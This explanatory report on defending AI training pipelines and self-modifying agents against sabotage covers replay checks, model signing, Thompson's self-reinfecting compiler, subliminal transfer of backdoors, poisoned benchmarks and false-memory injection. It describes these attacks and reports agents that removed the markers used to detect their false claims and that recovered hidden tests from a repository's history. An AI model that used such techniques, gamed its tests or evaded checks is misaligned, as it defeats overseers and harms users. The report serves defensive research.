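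For each chosen segment, the verifier loads the starting checkpoint, repeats the steps with the same data and calculates:

relative error = (distance between replayed and recorded end weights) ÷ (distance the weights moved during the segment)

Rounding alone should give a small error. Altered gradients, different data or a segment that nobody actually computed should give a larger one.

The main expense is the repeated computation. Suppose a run of 100,000 steps has 1,000 segments of 100 steps, and the verifier replays 50 of them. That adds 5% to the computing bill, or about $2.2 million for the $43.2 million run in the earlier example. The chance of catching an attack depends on how many segments it affected.

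| Attack | Segments affected | Chance that 50 replays include one | Replays needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alters a random tenth of the batches | Nearly all | Almost 100% | 1 |
| Alters only the last 1% of the run | 10 | 40% | 258 |
| Alters one segment | 1 | 5% | 950 |

Random checks are therefore likely to catch a payload that is active throughout the run but likely to miss a brief one. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted that a backdoor attack can start near the end of training, so a verifier should probably always replay the final segments as well as a random sample.

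Checkpoints also need a lot of storage. A model with 70 billion weights takes about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so 1,000 checkpoints need at least 140 terabytes, and the optimizer's own data could multiply that several times. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by making the random draw after each epoch (one pass through the data) and deleting the other segments. Large language models are often trained on most of their data only once, so their developers would need to draw more often.

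The table also assumes that replaying an altered segment always reveals the alteration. In practice, the verifier has to tolerate some rounding error, and an attacker can try to keep the changes within that tolerance. Liu and Tsai studied this for quantization and found that scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could pass for normal differences between machines. Their statistical test also failed to detect a targeted edit to the embedding, the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers. The figures for training would be different, but a saboteur could exploit the tolerance there too.

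Replay also misses a payload in code that both sides run, just as comparing machines within one cluster does. The verifier should therefore rebuild the training software from reviewed source and run it on separate machines.

Even a perfect replay can't detect poisoned data that somebody approved before the run. Banerjee and Aarne cite experiments by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with up to 13 billion weights. Banerjee and Aarne recommend auditable records of what data a developer used and where it came from. These records would help investigators trace malicious documents later, though they wouldn't identify them in advance.

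### Recorded transcripts and trusted hardware

Other proposals rely on a transcript, a detailed record of the code, data and intermediate weights. *Training Witnesses* (2026) describes a procedure for checking one. The verifier first confirms that a known program produced the transcript. It then hashes the final checkpoint and a sample of its values, and looks for the hashes in the transcript, so a checkpoint swapped after training would fail. Finally, it checks that the recorded updates follow the training method the developer declared beforehand. If the declared method contained a hidden backdoor, the transcript could pass every check.

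*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers similar methods for countries that don't trust each other. One is to test whether a checkpoint has memorized the data that, according to the transcript, it was just trained on. Another is to have individual chips occasionally record a hash of the weights in their memory, which would give a verifier evidence that didn't come from the training software. The paper rates chip logging as moderately feasible and one to five years away. A developer could use the same ideas internally, with one team training the model and another checking the transcript on a separate cluster.

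Cryptographic proofs could in principle show that every calculation was correct without anyone repeating it, but *OVIG* (2026) considers them too computationally demanding and difficult for routine training of large models. Trusted hardware, which isolates a program and signs a statement of what ran, is more efficient. But *OVIG* notes that the hardware's guarantees depend on this isolation, and that researchers have found ways to attack AI workloads running inside it. For now, most developers would probably do better to replay a few segments of training with independently built software.

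### Sign checkpoints and finished models

Signing a checkpoint protects against somebody replacing the file after training, which is a simpler attack than sabotaging the training itself. The training job saves a checkpoint, a separate service signs its hash, and every program that later loads the file checks the signature first. The service has to be separate because malicious code inside the training job could otherwise use the key to sign a tampered checkpoint. Even then, the service will sign whatever the job gives it, so a signature doesn't show that the training was sound.

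The signature should also cover the name of the run, the step number and the hash of the previous checkpoint. Otherwise an attacker could replace the latest checkpoint with an older one, and its signature would still be valid. The run would lose work without any obvious sign of tampering.

Checking the weights at deployment takes extra care, because they usually aren't in the container image. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a common system for running models on clusters. The cluster can check an image's signature before starting it, but a helper program usually then downloads the weights from storage. A company could therefore require signed images and still serve unverified weights.

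Kliukovkin proposed that the helper check the weights against an expected hash or a signature, and KServe's developers were still considering this in July 2026. Speed matters because engineers are likely to turn off a check that delays every new server. In tests, hashing the weights during the download added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate check afterwards added up to 53%. For a 140-gigabyte model, which took roughly 40 minutes to download, hashing during the download would add about two seconds, while a separate check would add up to 21 minutes. The check happens only once, so another program with access to the same storage could still change the weights afterwards.

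A developer's signature covers only the original weights, which leaves a further gap because many people run compressed, or quantized, versions made by someone else. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded enough about how its files were made for an outsider to repeat the process without guessing. When the researchers worked out the missing settings for four repositories, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor, so publishers could close much of this gap by recording a few more details. An exact match would still show only that the compression was honest, because files made from malicious original weights would also match.

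Tools for signing models are fairly new. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a common format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. A signature in this format can cover every file in a model's folder, including settings and templates, but Arif and colleagues say publishers on open model hubs rarely sign the whole set.

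NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has used the format since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its public catalogue. OpenSSF describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's model hub, signs models automatically when their makers upload them. This is convenient, but it protects a model only after upload. If somebody replaced the weights between training and upload, the hub would sign the replacement.

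Some users who could check signatures seem not to. Kliukovkin found that verification during download was still manual, although Red Hat distributes a tool that checks signatures after the files arrive. These examples all concern published models. A laboratory that keeps its weights private could sign and check every checkpoint without outsiders knowing, so public hubs are a poor guide to what the largest developers do internally.

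## Stop a payload from passing into the next version

Signatures and matching rebuilds connect a file to its source, but they can miss a payload that the build tools add. A compiler, which turns source code into a program a machine can run, could add malicious code to everything it builds. If engineers also use it to build its own next version, the payload can pass from version to version while the source stays clean. Thompson (1984) explained how to do this in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An AI system that helps build its successor could also pass on a payload, though by a different route.

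### A compiler that reinfects itself

Thompson, who helped create the Unix operating system, attacked the compiler for the C language. The compiler was written in C, so engineers used each version to compile the next.

Thompson first made the compiler look for a particular line in the source of Unix's login program. When the compiler found that line, it produced a login program that accepted either the user's real password or one Thompson had chosen. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this addition.

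Thompson then added code that detected when the compiler was compiling its own source and inserted both additions into the new compiler. This required a program that can reproduce its own text. Programmers already wrote such programs as a puzzle, and Thompson pointed out that they can carry any amount of extra code.

Finally, he compiled the altered source, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both additions from the source. Anyone who then used the installed compiler got another infected compiler from the clean compiler source, and a login program that accepted Thompson's password from the clean login source.

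Compilers can also contain harmless information that is missing from their source. Thompson's example was "\v", which stands for the vertical tab character. An old compiler doesn't recognise the symbol, so a programmer must first write the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source and compile it. The programmer can then replace the 11 with "\v", and only the compiled file still contains the number. Thompson described this as training the compiler, and said it was as close to a learning program as he had seen.

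In *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, Cox (2023) obtained Thompson's original code from about 1975 and ran it in a simulator. The code was only 99 lines, plus a 20-line script. An uninfected compiler turned the clean compiler source into a file of 10,724 bytes, while the infected one turned the same source into 12,918 bytes.

Thompson had tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. The group noticed a problem because the attack had a bug that a more careful attacker would have avoided. The bug made the compiler one byte larger each time it compiled itself. The group eventually broke the copying mechanism and ended up with a clean compiler, but Thompson says they never found out what had caused the problem.

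Later attackers have also targeted development tools. Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes XcodeGhost, a counterfeit version of Apple's programming tools that put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps in 2015. This resembles the part of Thompson's attack that put a backdoor in the login program. Wheeler also repeats a programmer's story about a compiler that did the same and reinfected itself, but that is an anecdote.

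### Compile the source twice

Wheeler's countermeasure, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. Suppose a developer has a suspect compiler, A, and the source code that supposedly produced it. In the simplest case, where A's makers built it with a copy of itself, the procedure is:

1. Find an independent compiler, T, that can compile A's source.
2. Compile A's source with T. Call the result B.
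3. Compile A's source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, byte by byte.

B will normally differ from A, because two compilers translate the same source in different ways. But if A is genuine, A and B should behave identically, so they should produce the same file when they compile the same source. If A contains Thompson's additions and T doesn't, C will be clean and won't match A. In Cox's example, the difference would be about 2,200 bytes.

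If an older version with different source built A, the developer uses that older source in the second step. Wheeler formally proved the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and one deliberately corrupted compiler. He credits Henry Spencer with the idea.

A match proves something only if T can compile the source, including any unusual language features it uses, and the compiler that the source describes is deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input. As with other rebuilds, engineers have to rule out innocent explanations for a mismatch before they suspect an attack. For example, two of Cox's infected compilers differed only because each contained the name of its source file.

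T must also be free of any payload that would affect this test, as must the machine that runs T and the program that compares the files. T may be malicious in other ways. It can be slow and lack most features, so the developer could write a small one for this test. Wheeler points out that the defender can choose T after the attack, which makes it hard for an attacker to prepare for T.

As with any rebuild, malicious source code would also produce a match, so somebody has to review the source. Wheeler says double-compiling would not typically detect something like the poorly documented code that Microsoft's Visual Studio once added to report on users' programs. But he considers the method worthwhile because it lets people review source code instead of compiled files, which are much harder to read.

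The two compilers also have to be independent in practice. GNU Mes is a small compiler that volunteers use as the starting point for building a whole operating system from source. They rebuilt it on three versions of Linux and got identical files. But all three rebuilds used some version of GCC and shared other software, so Wheeler thinks the result adds only limited confidence. The volunteers later used a different compiler as well.

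Using compiler T for everything would only transfer all the trust from A to T. With double-compiling, an attacker has to compromise both compilers in the same way, and an equivalent for AI would need the same property.

### An AI that builds its successor

*Is a Self-Iterating AGI Vulnerable to Thompson-style Trojans?*, an essay posted on an internet forum, asks whether the attack would work on an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI able to handle a very wide range of tasks. The essay describes compilers and AI with the same scheme, in which a system f processes inputs S to produce its successor, f′, and the successor processes new inputs S′ to produce the next version:

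f(S) → f′

f′(S′) → f″

For a compiler, f is the compiled program and S is the source code. For an AI, f is the trained model, and S is the training data and the design of the network.

The essay imagines a tester asking the AI which futures it values. The AI says it likes futures with lots of suffering, and the tester tells it to correct this in the next version. The AI could change its successor's values, or it could instead train the successor to give acceptable answers and to train later versions to do the same. The essay argues that people would have no real way to find out which it had done. The claim applies only to an AI that understands itself thoroughly and has to use itself to build the next version.

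The essay is too pessimistic about compilers, because it says the only remedy is to start again from scratch and doesn't mention double-compiling. Its scheme also leaves out a step that matters for AI. At present, a model doesn't turn training data into its successor by itself. Ordinary training software does that, and the current model supplies some of the inputs:

training software (code, data, grades) → next model

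Thompson's infected compiler added its payload while translating the source, so nobody could find the payload in the source. A model has to put its payload into code, data or grades, which the developer can save and examine. Examining them helps only if someone can recognise the payload.

| Work the current model does | How it could pass on a payload | What carries over from Thompson's attack | What doesn't |
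|---|---|---|---|
| Writes training code | Changes the loss calculation or weakens a data filter | A corrupted tool builds its own successor | The malicious code remains in the source, where a reviewer can find it |
| Writes or selects data | Includes examples that teach the hidden behaviour | The inputs can look clean | The successor may inherit only part of the behaviour |
| Grades the successor | Gives high marks to answers that fit a hidden goal | The successor depends on a corrupted tool's output | A person or another model can grade the same answers again |

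A model may be better than Thompson's compiler at recognising its targets. His code searched for exact lines of text, so a programmer who happened to rewrite one of them would have disabled the attack. A model that understands code could recognise a training script in almost any form. But the infected compiler copied its payload exactly every time, which a model isn't guaranteed to do.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) tested the analogy on self-modifying coding agents, which repeatedly measure their performance on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) and rewrite themselves to do better. The attack poisoned the benchmark so that the agents introduced security flaws while trying to improve. It worked in some settings, but not for every flaw, benchmark or model. In some cases the contamination persisted even after further rounds of improvement on a clean or security-focused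 benchmark. This is the most direct evidence that a payload can survive self-modification, and it suggests that replacing a poisoned input may not undo the damage.

A compromised model could do a lot of harm even without corrupting its successor. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent in 2028 that has been adding subtle flaws to American software. When researchers discover this nine months later, nobody can tell which of its code is safe, so companies and the government have to rewrite huge amounts of it. Logs that record which agent and model version made each change would reduce the amount of code that has to be rewritten.

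*ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning*, from the research organisation Forethought, describes a worse possibility, in which a model with a secret loyalty does nearly all of a company's AI research and tampers with development so that future models share its loyalty. Forethought expects such attacks to become potentially catastrophic once AI systems match human experts at AI research. This scenario is hypothetical, but parts of it can be tested now, including whether a model's hidden traits can be passed on through data that look harmless.

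### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pick up another's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) describes the original method and repeats part of it.

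The researchers give a model a trait, for example by telling it that it loves owls. This model, the teacher, produces unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They filter out anything that refers to the trait and fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining data. They also fine-tune a control student on similar data from a model without the trait. Finally, they ask both students neutral questions, such as what their favourite animal is.

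In the repeat experiments, each student learned from 10,000 lists of numbers. The effect was sometimes very large. With the model Qwen, a student whose teacher had been told to love Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 0.06% for a control student. A simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones (it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance), so the student evidently picked up something the classifier missed.

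However, the results varied a lot. Some students became less likely to name the animal that their teacher loved. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma model and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. The training also had side effects that a developer might notice. After learning from an animal-loving teacher, Qwen gave a proper one-word answer only about half the time, compared with about 99% before.

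In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested behaviours more complicated than a favourite animal, including a backdoor. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, then had it write lists of numbers. The student models were trained on these lists, which contained no names or French words.

| Behaviour | Teacher | Student | Comparison |
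|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in French after a female name | 95.5% | 23.5% | 0.0% with a male name or no name |
| Tries to cheat at a chess game | Nearly always | 58.3% | 10.9% for the original model |
| Counts letters correctly | 95.2% | 59.8% | 27.3% for the original model |

The chess and backdoor students learned only from numbers, and the letter-counting student learned only from answers to unrelated instructions. The backdoor also worked in 20.2% of cases that used names the teacher hadn't been trained on. A student can therefore inherit both a hidden behaviour and the condition that triggers it.

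Dubiński and colleagues made the transfer easier than it might be in practice. For the backdoor, they kept the half of the teacher's answers most characteristic of it, and gave the student the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as the token it chose. When they used only the chosen tokens, they needed 4.5 million lists instead of 90,000, and the student answered in French at most 17.0% of the time. They present the results as proof that transfer is possible, not as a measure of how often it happens in commercial training.

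The backdoor could weaken over several generations. The students kept about a quarter of the teacher's backdoor rate. If every generation kept the same proportion, the rate would fall from 95.5% to 23.5%, then to about 6% and then to about 1.4%. Nobody has shown that the proportion stays constant, and a model that deliberately reinforced the behaviour could stop the decline. Passive inheritance still looks much less dependable than Thompson's method.

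### When the effect depends on a shared base

In the original experiments, a trait passed from teacher to student only if both started from the same base model. A love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. Dubiński and colleagues found the same with letter counting. A student based on NVIDIA's Nemotron scored 9.5% after learning from a Qwen teacher, compared with 9.3% for its control. Direct training raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the task.

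Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a trait passes from teacher to student because it acts like a steering vector, which the student learns to imitate. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to push it towards a behaviour. Much of the teacher's vector is specific to that model, so it has less effect on a different one. The study also found that traits a vector couldn't produce, such as a love of raccoons, didn't pass to the student.

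This explanation is probably incomplete. Dubiński and colleagues trained steering vectors directly on their tasks, and even the best vector did worse than the students on unfamiliar problems. On counts higher than any in the teacher's training, the student was right 11.1% of the time and the vector 0%.

Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the rest unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) suggests that LoRA strengthens the effect by keeping the student close to the base model. If either is right, the effect might be weaker when a developer retrains all of a model's weights, so small LoRA experiments may exaggerate the danger to a large training run.

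Transfer doesn't always require a shared base model, though. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found weak transfer between different base models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) adapted subliminal learning into a poisoning attack that worked across different models and survived 11 defences applied to the data, including paraphrasing every example with another model. One explanation is that the poisoned data still contained faint traces of the trait's meaning, which any model could pick up.

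Transfer is strongest when a developer continues training the current model, or another model from the same base, on the current model's output. A successor trained from random weights would probably inherit less from that output. This is an extrapolation from failed transfers between models from different companies, and successive models from one company may have more in common.

None of these experiments transferred a loyalty that led the student to make its own plans to serve it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* lists this possibility as an open question.

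### Why nobody can double-compile a model

Double-compiling works because source code has a fixed meaning, so two sound compilers must produce programs that behave the same way. Instructions for writing training data don't determine exactly what gets written. If a developer asks two sound models to write 10,000 examples of good answers, they will write different examples, and successors trained on them will have different weights. A mismatch would be normal even without an attack, so it couldn't reveal one.

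Even if rounding differences didn't prevent an exact repeat of the training run, the repeat would not show that the old model is free of a payload, because a payload in the training data would affect both runs. Nobody can reliably read a training set and predict everything a model will learn from it, so the data can't substitute for reviewed source code either.

The developer could instead train one successor on the suspect model's data and another on an independent model's, then compare their behaviour. This would roughly double the cost of training, and ordinary differences between the two might hide a suspicious one. The comparison would also miss a backdoor if the tests didn't include its trigger, such as the female names in the French example.

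Double-compiling is still useful for the ordinary software around the model, including the compilers that build the training programs. For the model itself, developers have to rely on weaker substitutes.

### Use a model from an independent lineage

A model's lineage is the chain of earlier models that supplied its weights, training data or code. A developer can ask a model from a different lineage to review the current model's training code or to grade the successor's answers a second time. An attacker would then have to compromise both models, or hide the payload well enough that the second model misses it.

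Suppose each lineage has a 2% chance of being compromised. If the two are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 0.04%. But if half of each model's risk comes from a source they share, such as the same poisoned text from the internet, the chance is about 1%. The second model would then halve the risk instead of reducing it fifty-fold. Models from different companies can still share a source of risk, because the companies may train on the same public text, and some train on each other's output. The developer should find out as much as it can about where the second model came from.

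Independent models are less useful for training data than for code. If the developer replaces the current model's data with another model's, it has to trust the other model instead, as it would if it used T for everything. The shared-base experiments suggest that the change would reduce subliminal transfer, but the new model could have a payload of its own. Using the second model to check the first one's data is closer to double-compiling, but this check may miss a signal hidden in ordinary numbers. Rewriting the data didn't stop the attack in *Phantom Transfer* either.

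The current model is often the best one the developer has, so using data from a weaker independent model could also make the successor less capable. A reasonable compromise is to use the independent model where a person can check its objections, starting with changes to the training code and disputed grades.

### Retrain from an older clean checkpoint

The developers of the programming language Go avoid Thompson's attack by never requiring the Go compiler to compile itself, according to Cox. They compile each version with an earlier release, going back to Go 1.4, which was written in C. Anyone can start there and rebuild every later version, so a payload that exists only in a compiled file won't pass into the rebuilt versions.

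An AI developer could likewise go back to a checkpoint saved before a suspected compromise and train a new version from it. But the developer would have to discard any data the suspect model generated, as well as its weights. Subliminal learning works best when two models share the same base, as the old checkpoint and the suspect model do, so training on that data could pass the payload on. The developer would also have to review any training code the suspect model wrote.

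This is possible only if the developer has kept the older data and code separately and can tell which model produced what. The developer also has to know roughly when the compromise began, because even an old checkpoint could contain the backdoor. If poisoned text entered the first stage of training, every later checkpoint could be affected.

Engineers can rebuild Go's chain of compilers on ordinary computers, but rebuilding five generations of a model at $43.2 million each, as in the earlier example, would cost $216 million. Most developers could afford to repeat only the latest stages, so they should keep at least one signed checkpoint from before their models began to produce much of their own training data.

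### Keep people in charge of the trusted base

People can write and review the trusted base, the loss calculation and the data filters, even though they can't write everything that goes into a large model. Models could be allowed to propose changes to this code, but not to approve them.

AI already writes most of the code that at least one laboratory merges, so developers would have to deliberately reserve this work for people, which would slow some improvements. A fast loss calculation for thousands of accelerators is hard to write and even harder to review. The developer can instead keep a short, slow version that people understand and regularly check the fast version's results against it. Amazon similarly checks training software against trusted references. This borrows another idea from double-compiling, in which Wheeler's second compiler can also be too slow for everyday use.

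The trusted base has to include the tools underneath the training code. Thompson warned that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could carry the same kind of attack, and that it becomes harder to detect at lower levels. Double-compiling can check the compilers. Chips are more difficult to check because, as Wheeler notes, showing that two pieces of hardware are identical is much harder than comparing two files.

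Human control does not remove the risk from insiders. Thompson worked at the same laboratory as the group that installed his compiler, so even code written entirely by a trusted colleague needs a second person's review.

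## Contain, test and reverse changes in a self-modifying system

People can keep control of the trusted base and still leave most of a self-modifying system open to change. Some research systems produce several new versions of themselves a day. Outside material, such as a set of test tasks or a web page, can influence those versions without anyone editing the code. The developer therefore needs to check each change before it takes effect and be able to undo it if the check misses a problem.

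### What these systems can rewrite

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example of a coding agent that modifies itself. The agent consists of a language model, whose weights never change, and a Python program that gives the model its tools, instructions and working methods. In each round, fixed software picks an existing version of the agent. That version studies the records of its own benchmark attempts, chooses an improvement and writes it into its code to produce a new version. The new version joins an archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over 80 rounds in about two weeks, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, rose from 20% to 50%.

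That agent couldn't change the archive or the method of choosing versions, but other systems have fewer fixed parts. SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, edits its own full codebase, according to the survey in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself. Live-SWE-Agent, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), changes its tools while it is working, so there is no natural pause for someone to check the change.

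Many ordinary assistants also change themselves in a small way. Some keep a persistent memory, a store of notes they consult in later sessions. Others load skills, folders of instructions and scripts for particular jobs.

| System | What it can write | How an outside payload could become permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its tools, instructions and working methods | A poisoned benchmark rewards a harmful tool, which later versions inherit |
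| SICA | Its whole codebase | A poisoned benchmark leads it to add a harmful standing instruction |
| Hyperagents | Its working instructions and its self-modification procedure | The payload could also affect how it makes later changes |
| Live-SWE-Agent | Its tools, during a task | A malicious file influences a new tool that the agent then keeps |
| Assistant with memory | Notes about users and projects | A document causes it to save a false note |
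| Agent with skills | Its skills folder, if it has permission | Someone installs a malicious skill, or the agent writes one after reading malicious text |

### A benchmark that taught agents a security flaw

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno attacked the first three of these systems by controlling only the benchmark. Its tasks asked for programs that fetch data over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic. Such a program normally checks the certificate that proves the server's identity. The poisoned benchmark used servers with untrusted certificates, so only a program that skipped the check could pass. The researchers then ran each agent three times on each of ten ordinary tasks where skipping the check was unnecessary and dangerous.

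The table shows how many of the 30 solutions skipped the check. For the last three columns, the researchers let a contaminated agent keep modifying itself on a different benchmark.

| System and model | Clean benchmark only | Poisoned benchmark | Then a clean benchmark | Then a general security benchmark | Then one penalising this flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine (altered), Qwen3.5 | 0 | 30 | 28 | 27 | 8 |
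| SICA, Qwen3.5 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Hyperagents, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |

Switching to a clean benchmark had almost no effect, because it didn't reward the agents for removing the bad instruction. Even with a benchmark aimed at this flaw, only Hyperagents removed the instruction completely. SICA kept a milder version, and the Darwin Gödel Machine developed a safe tool but kept the harmful one too.

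These figures overstate the attack's reliability. It worked on the Darwin Gödel Machine only after the researchers had altered its prompt, because the original contained an instruction to seek general improvements instead of fixes for particular tasks. Two other models wrote safe code even with the altered prompt. Attempts to plant a custom backdoor mostly failed. Every task in the poisoned benchmark also pushed the agent towards the same flaw, and nobody has shown that a few poisoned tasks in a large benchmark would be enough to produce it.

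### False memories

An attacker can change an agent's memory without access to the memory store. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who control only a document that the assistant reads. The attack succeeds only if the assistant saves a false note about its user, retrieves the note in a later conversation, and acts on it. One example is a note that the user always wants exported files sent to a particular address.

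GPT-5.5 saved the false notes in up to 99.8% of trials and Kimi-K2.6 in 95%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of 200 notes meant to change its actions. Where a separate program managed the memory, all three stages succeeded in 41–74% of tests of conversational behaviour. For agents using tools, they succeeded in up to 66% of tests, but these included only tasks related to the attacker's goal, so the rate would presumably be lower across an agent's ordinary work.

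*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found that poisoned memories shifted 55–67% of their responses towards the attacker's target. The same agents completed 91–97% of tasks correctly when their memories were clean, so doing well on ordinary tasks does not show that an agent can resist poisoning. Poisoned notes that arrived through tools or other agents did more harm than those from users. Some earlier figures may be too high. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that one attack with a claimed injection rate above 95% was tested largely in idealised conditions.

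Filters have a mixed record. In *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), a filter designed to remove malicious instructions detected none of the poisoned notes. ChatGPT caught 85% of those phrased as commands but only 6% of those phrased as descriptions. AM-Sentry, a detector the researchers built and tested themselves, reliably caught both kinds. Pulipaka and colleagues found that some defences reduced the number of false notes saved but worked poorly on some models and against attackers who adapted to them.

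A developer can reduce the damage from false notes without recognising every one. Each note should record the document, tool or person it came from, so that an administrator can later delete everything from a bad source. Notes based on outside text should require the user's confirmation. No note should be able to grant a permission, even if it convincingly appears to record the user's wishes.

### Let the system propose changes but not install them

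Changes to code, standing instructions and skills are less frequent than new memories, so they can go through a stricter procedure:

1. The system submits the change, its reasons and the material that prompted it. It has no permission to install anything.
2. A separate service builds the new version on an isolated machine, with a time limit and no credentials.
3. The service runs tests that the system can neither read nor edit, and checks whether the new version asks for more permissions.
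4. A person approves or rejects the change.
5. The new version does a small share of the work while the old version does the rest.
6. An archive keeps the new version, its parent and the test results, along with copies of the memory, skills and benchmark it used.

Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in sandboxes with time limits and limited network access. They monitored the changes and kept a full history of them, but new versions entered the archive automatically. A person could have approved each one, since 80 versions in two weeks is only about six a day, but this becomes harder if a system produces hundreds.

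The tests have to be out of the system's reach because agents sometimes tamper with them. In an experiment on reducing false claims, such as saying a test had been run when it hadn't, the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes removed the markers that researchers used to detect those claims, The Decoder reports. An agent can also cheat just by reading the tests. Roesner and Kohno found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recovered hidden tests and answers from a code repository's history, although the current files didn't include them. The researchers deleted the history before continuing.

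Language models are unreliable final reviewers. In the runs with Qwen3.5, all three members of SICA's committee endorsed skipping certificate checks everywhere. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the agent itself flagged the instruction as a security problem, but the committee only asked for simpler guidance and the instruction stayed. Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer that could veto insecure changes. It approved the first bad proposal because strict checking would have failed the benchmark, but it rejected the next one.

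A fixed rule that does not depend on the benchmark score would be more reliable here. An ordinary code scanner can reject any change that turns off certificate checks, though it will miss flaws that nobody has written a rule for. Reviewers should also ask whether a change that fixes one benchmark's failures makes sense for other work.

The trial on limited work can easily miss rare misbehavior. If a contaminated version misbehaves in one task out of 500, a trial of 100 tasks has an 82% chance of missing it (0.998¹⁰⁰). The trial is still worthwhile because it leaves less bad work to undo if somebody discovers the problem soon afterwards.

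### Keep the trusted base small

For a self-modifying system, the trusted base should include the program that installs new versions, the hidden tests, the permission settings, the archive, the logs and the switch that stops the system. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring an unmodifiable part that could evaluate and halt the rest of the system. Their fixed archive and selection method are a step in that direction. A system like Hyperagents can edit its own self-modification procedure, so these checks have to come from separate software.

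People have to read all of the trusted base and reread it whenever it changes, so every addition means more work. If an engineer can carefully review 200 lines an hour, a trusted base of 2,000 lines takes ten hours and one of 100,000 lines takes 500. A second reviewer doubles both figures. Engineers are unlikely to repeat a 500-hour review after every update.

The language model should stay outside the trusted base. It can write changes and comment on them because other checks follow. But if a model's approval alone can install a change, the trusted base includes billions of weights that nobody can interpret.

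Keeping these components fixed also prevents the system from improving its own tests, so they gradually become outdated. People have to update them, and a second person has to approve each update.

### Find the last clean version

Suppose a system has produced 64 versions of itself in a single line, starting from a version 0 that engineers wrote and reviewed. Somebody finds a payload in version 64 and develops a reliable test for it. The payload could have arrived in any of the 64 versions. Testing the middle version halves the possibilities, and six halvings reduce 64 to one. If the payload arrived in version 23, the search looks like this:

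| Test | Version tested | Payload found? | The first affected version is among |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | Yes | 1–32 |
| 2 | 16 | No | 17–32 |
| 3 | 24 | Yes | 17–24 |
| 4 | 20 | No | 21–24 |
| 5 | 22 | No | 23–24 |
| 6 | 23 | Yes | 23 |

The developer can then restore version 22 with the memory and skills it had at the time. The records of how version 22 wrote version 23 may show where the payload came from. The developer has to remove that source before the system modifies itself again. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, SICA picked up the flaw within one or two rounds, so a restored agent that is still exposed to the same poisoned benchmark could soon be contaminated again.

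This search relies on the test being right every time. Suppose the test misses the payload 20% of the time but never raises a false alarm. The search above tests three affected versions, so the chance that all three results are correct is 51% (0.8³). If the test misses the payload in version 32, the search moves on to versions 33–64. It finds the payload in each one it tests and wrongly identifies version 33 as the first affected version. The developer then restores version 32, which also contains the payload.

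Running each test up to three times, and treating any detection as a positive result, reduces the chance of a miss to 0.8%. The whole search would then be right about 98% of the time. This works only if the misses are random, because a test that never includes the payload's trigger will miss the payload every time.

The partly cleaned Darwin Gödel Machine still wrote the flaw in 8 of 30 solutions. At that rate, a test with one task would miss the flaw by chance about 73% of the time, and a test with ten tasks about 4% of the time, if the results are independent.

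False alarms do less harm. If the test wrongly flagged version 16, the developer would restore version 15 and lose seven good versions, but the restored version would be clean.

The search can also fail if the developer has deleted old versions. If only versions 41–64 remain and all of them contain the payload, a search that assumes an earlier version was clean will wrongly identify version 41 as the source. The developer should therefore test the oldest saved version first. If it contains the payload, engineers have to start again from the original source and reapply the changes they have reviewed. An agent's code takes up little space, unlike a model's checkpoints, so there is rarely a good reason to delete old versions. If the payload was already in version 0 or in the underlying language model, restoring an earlier version won't remove it.

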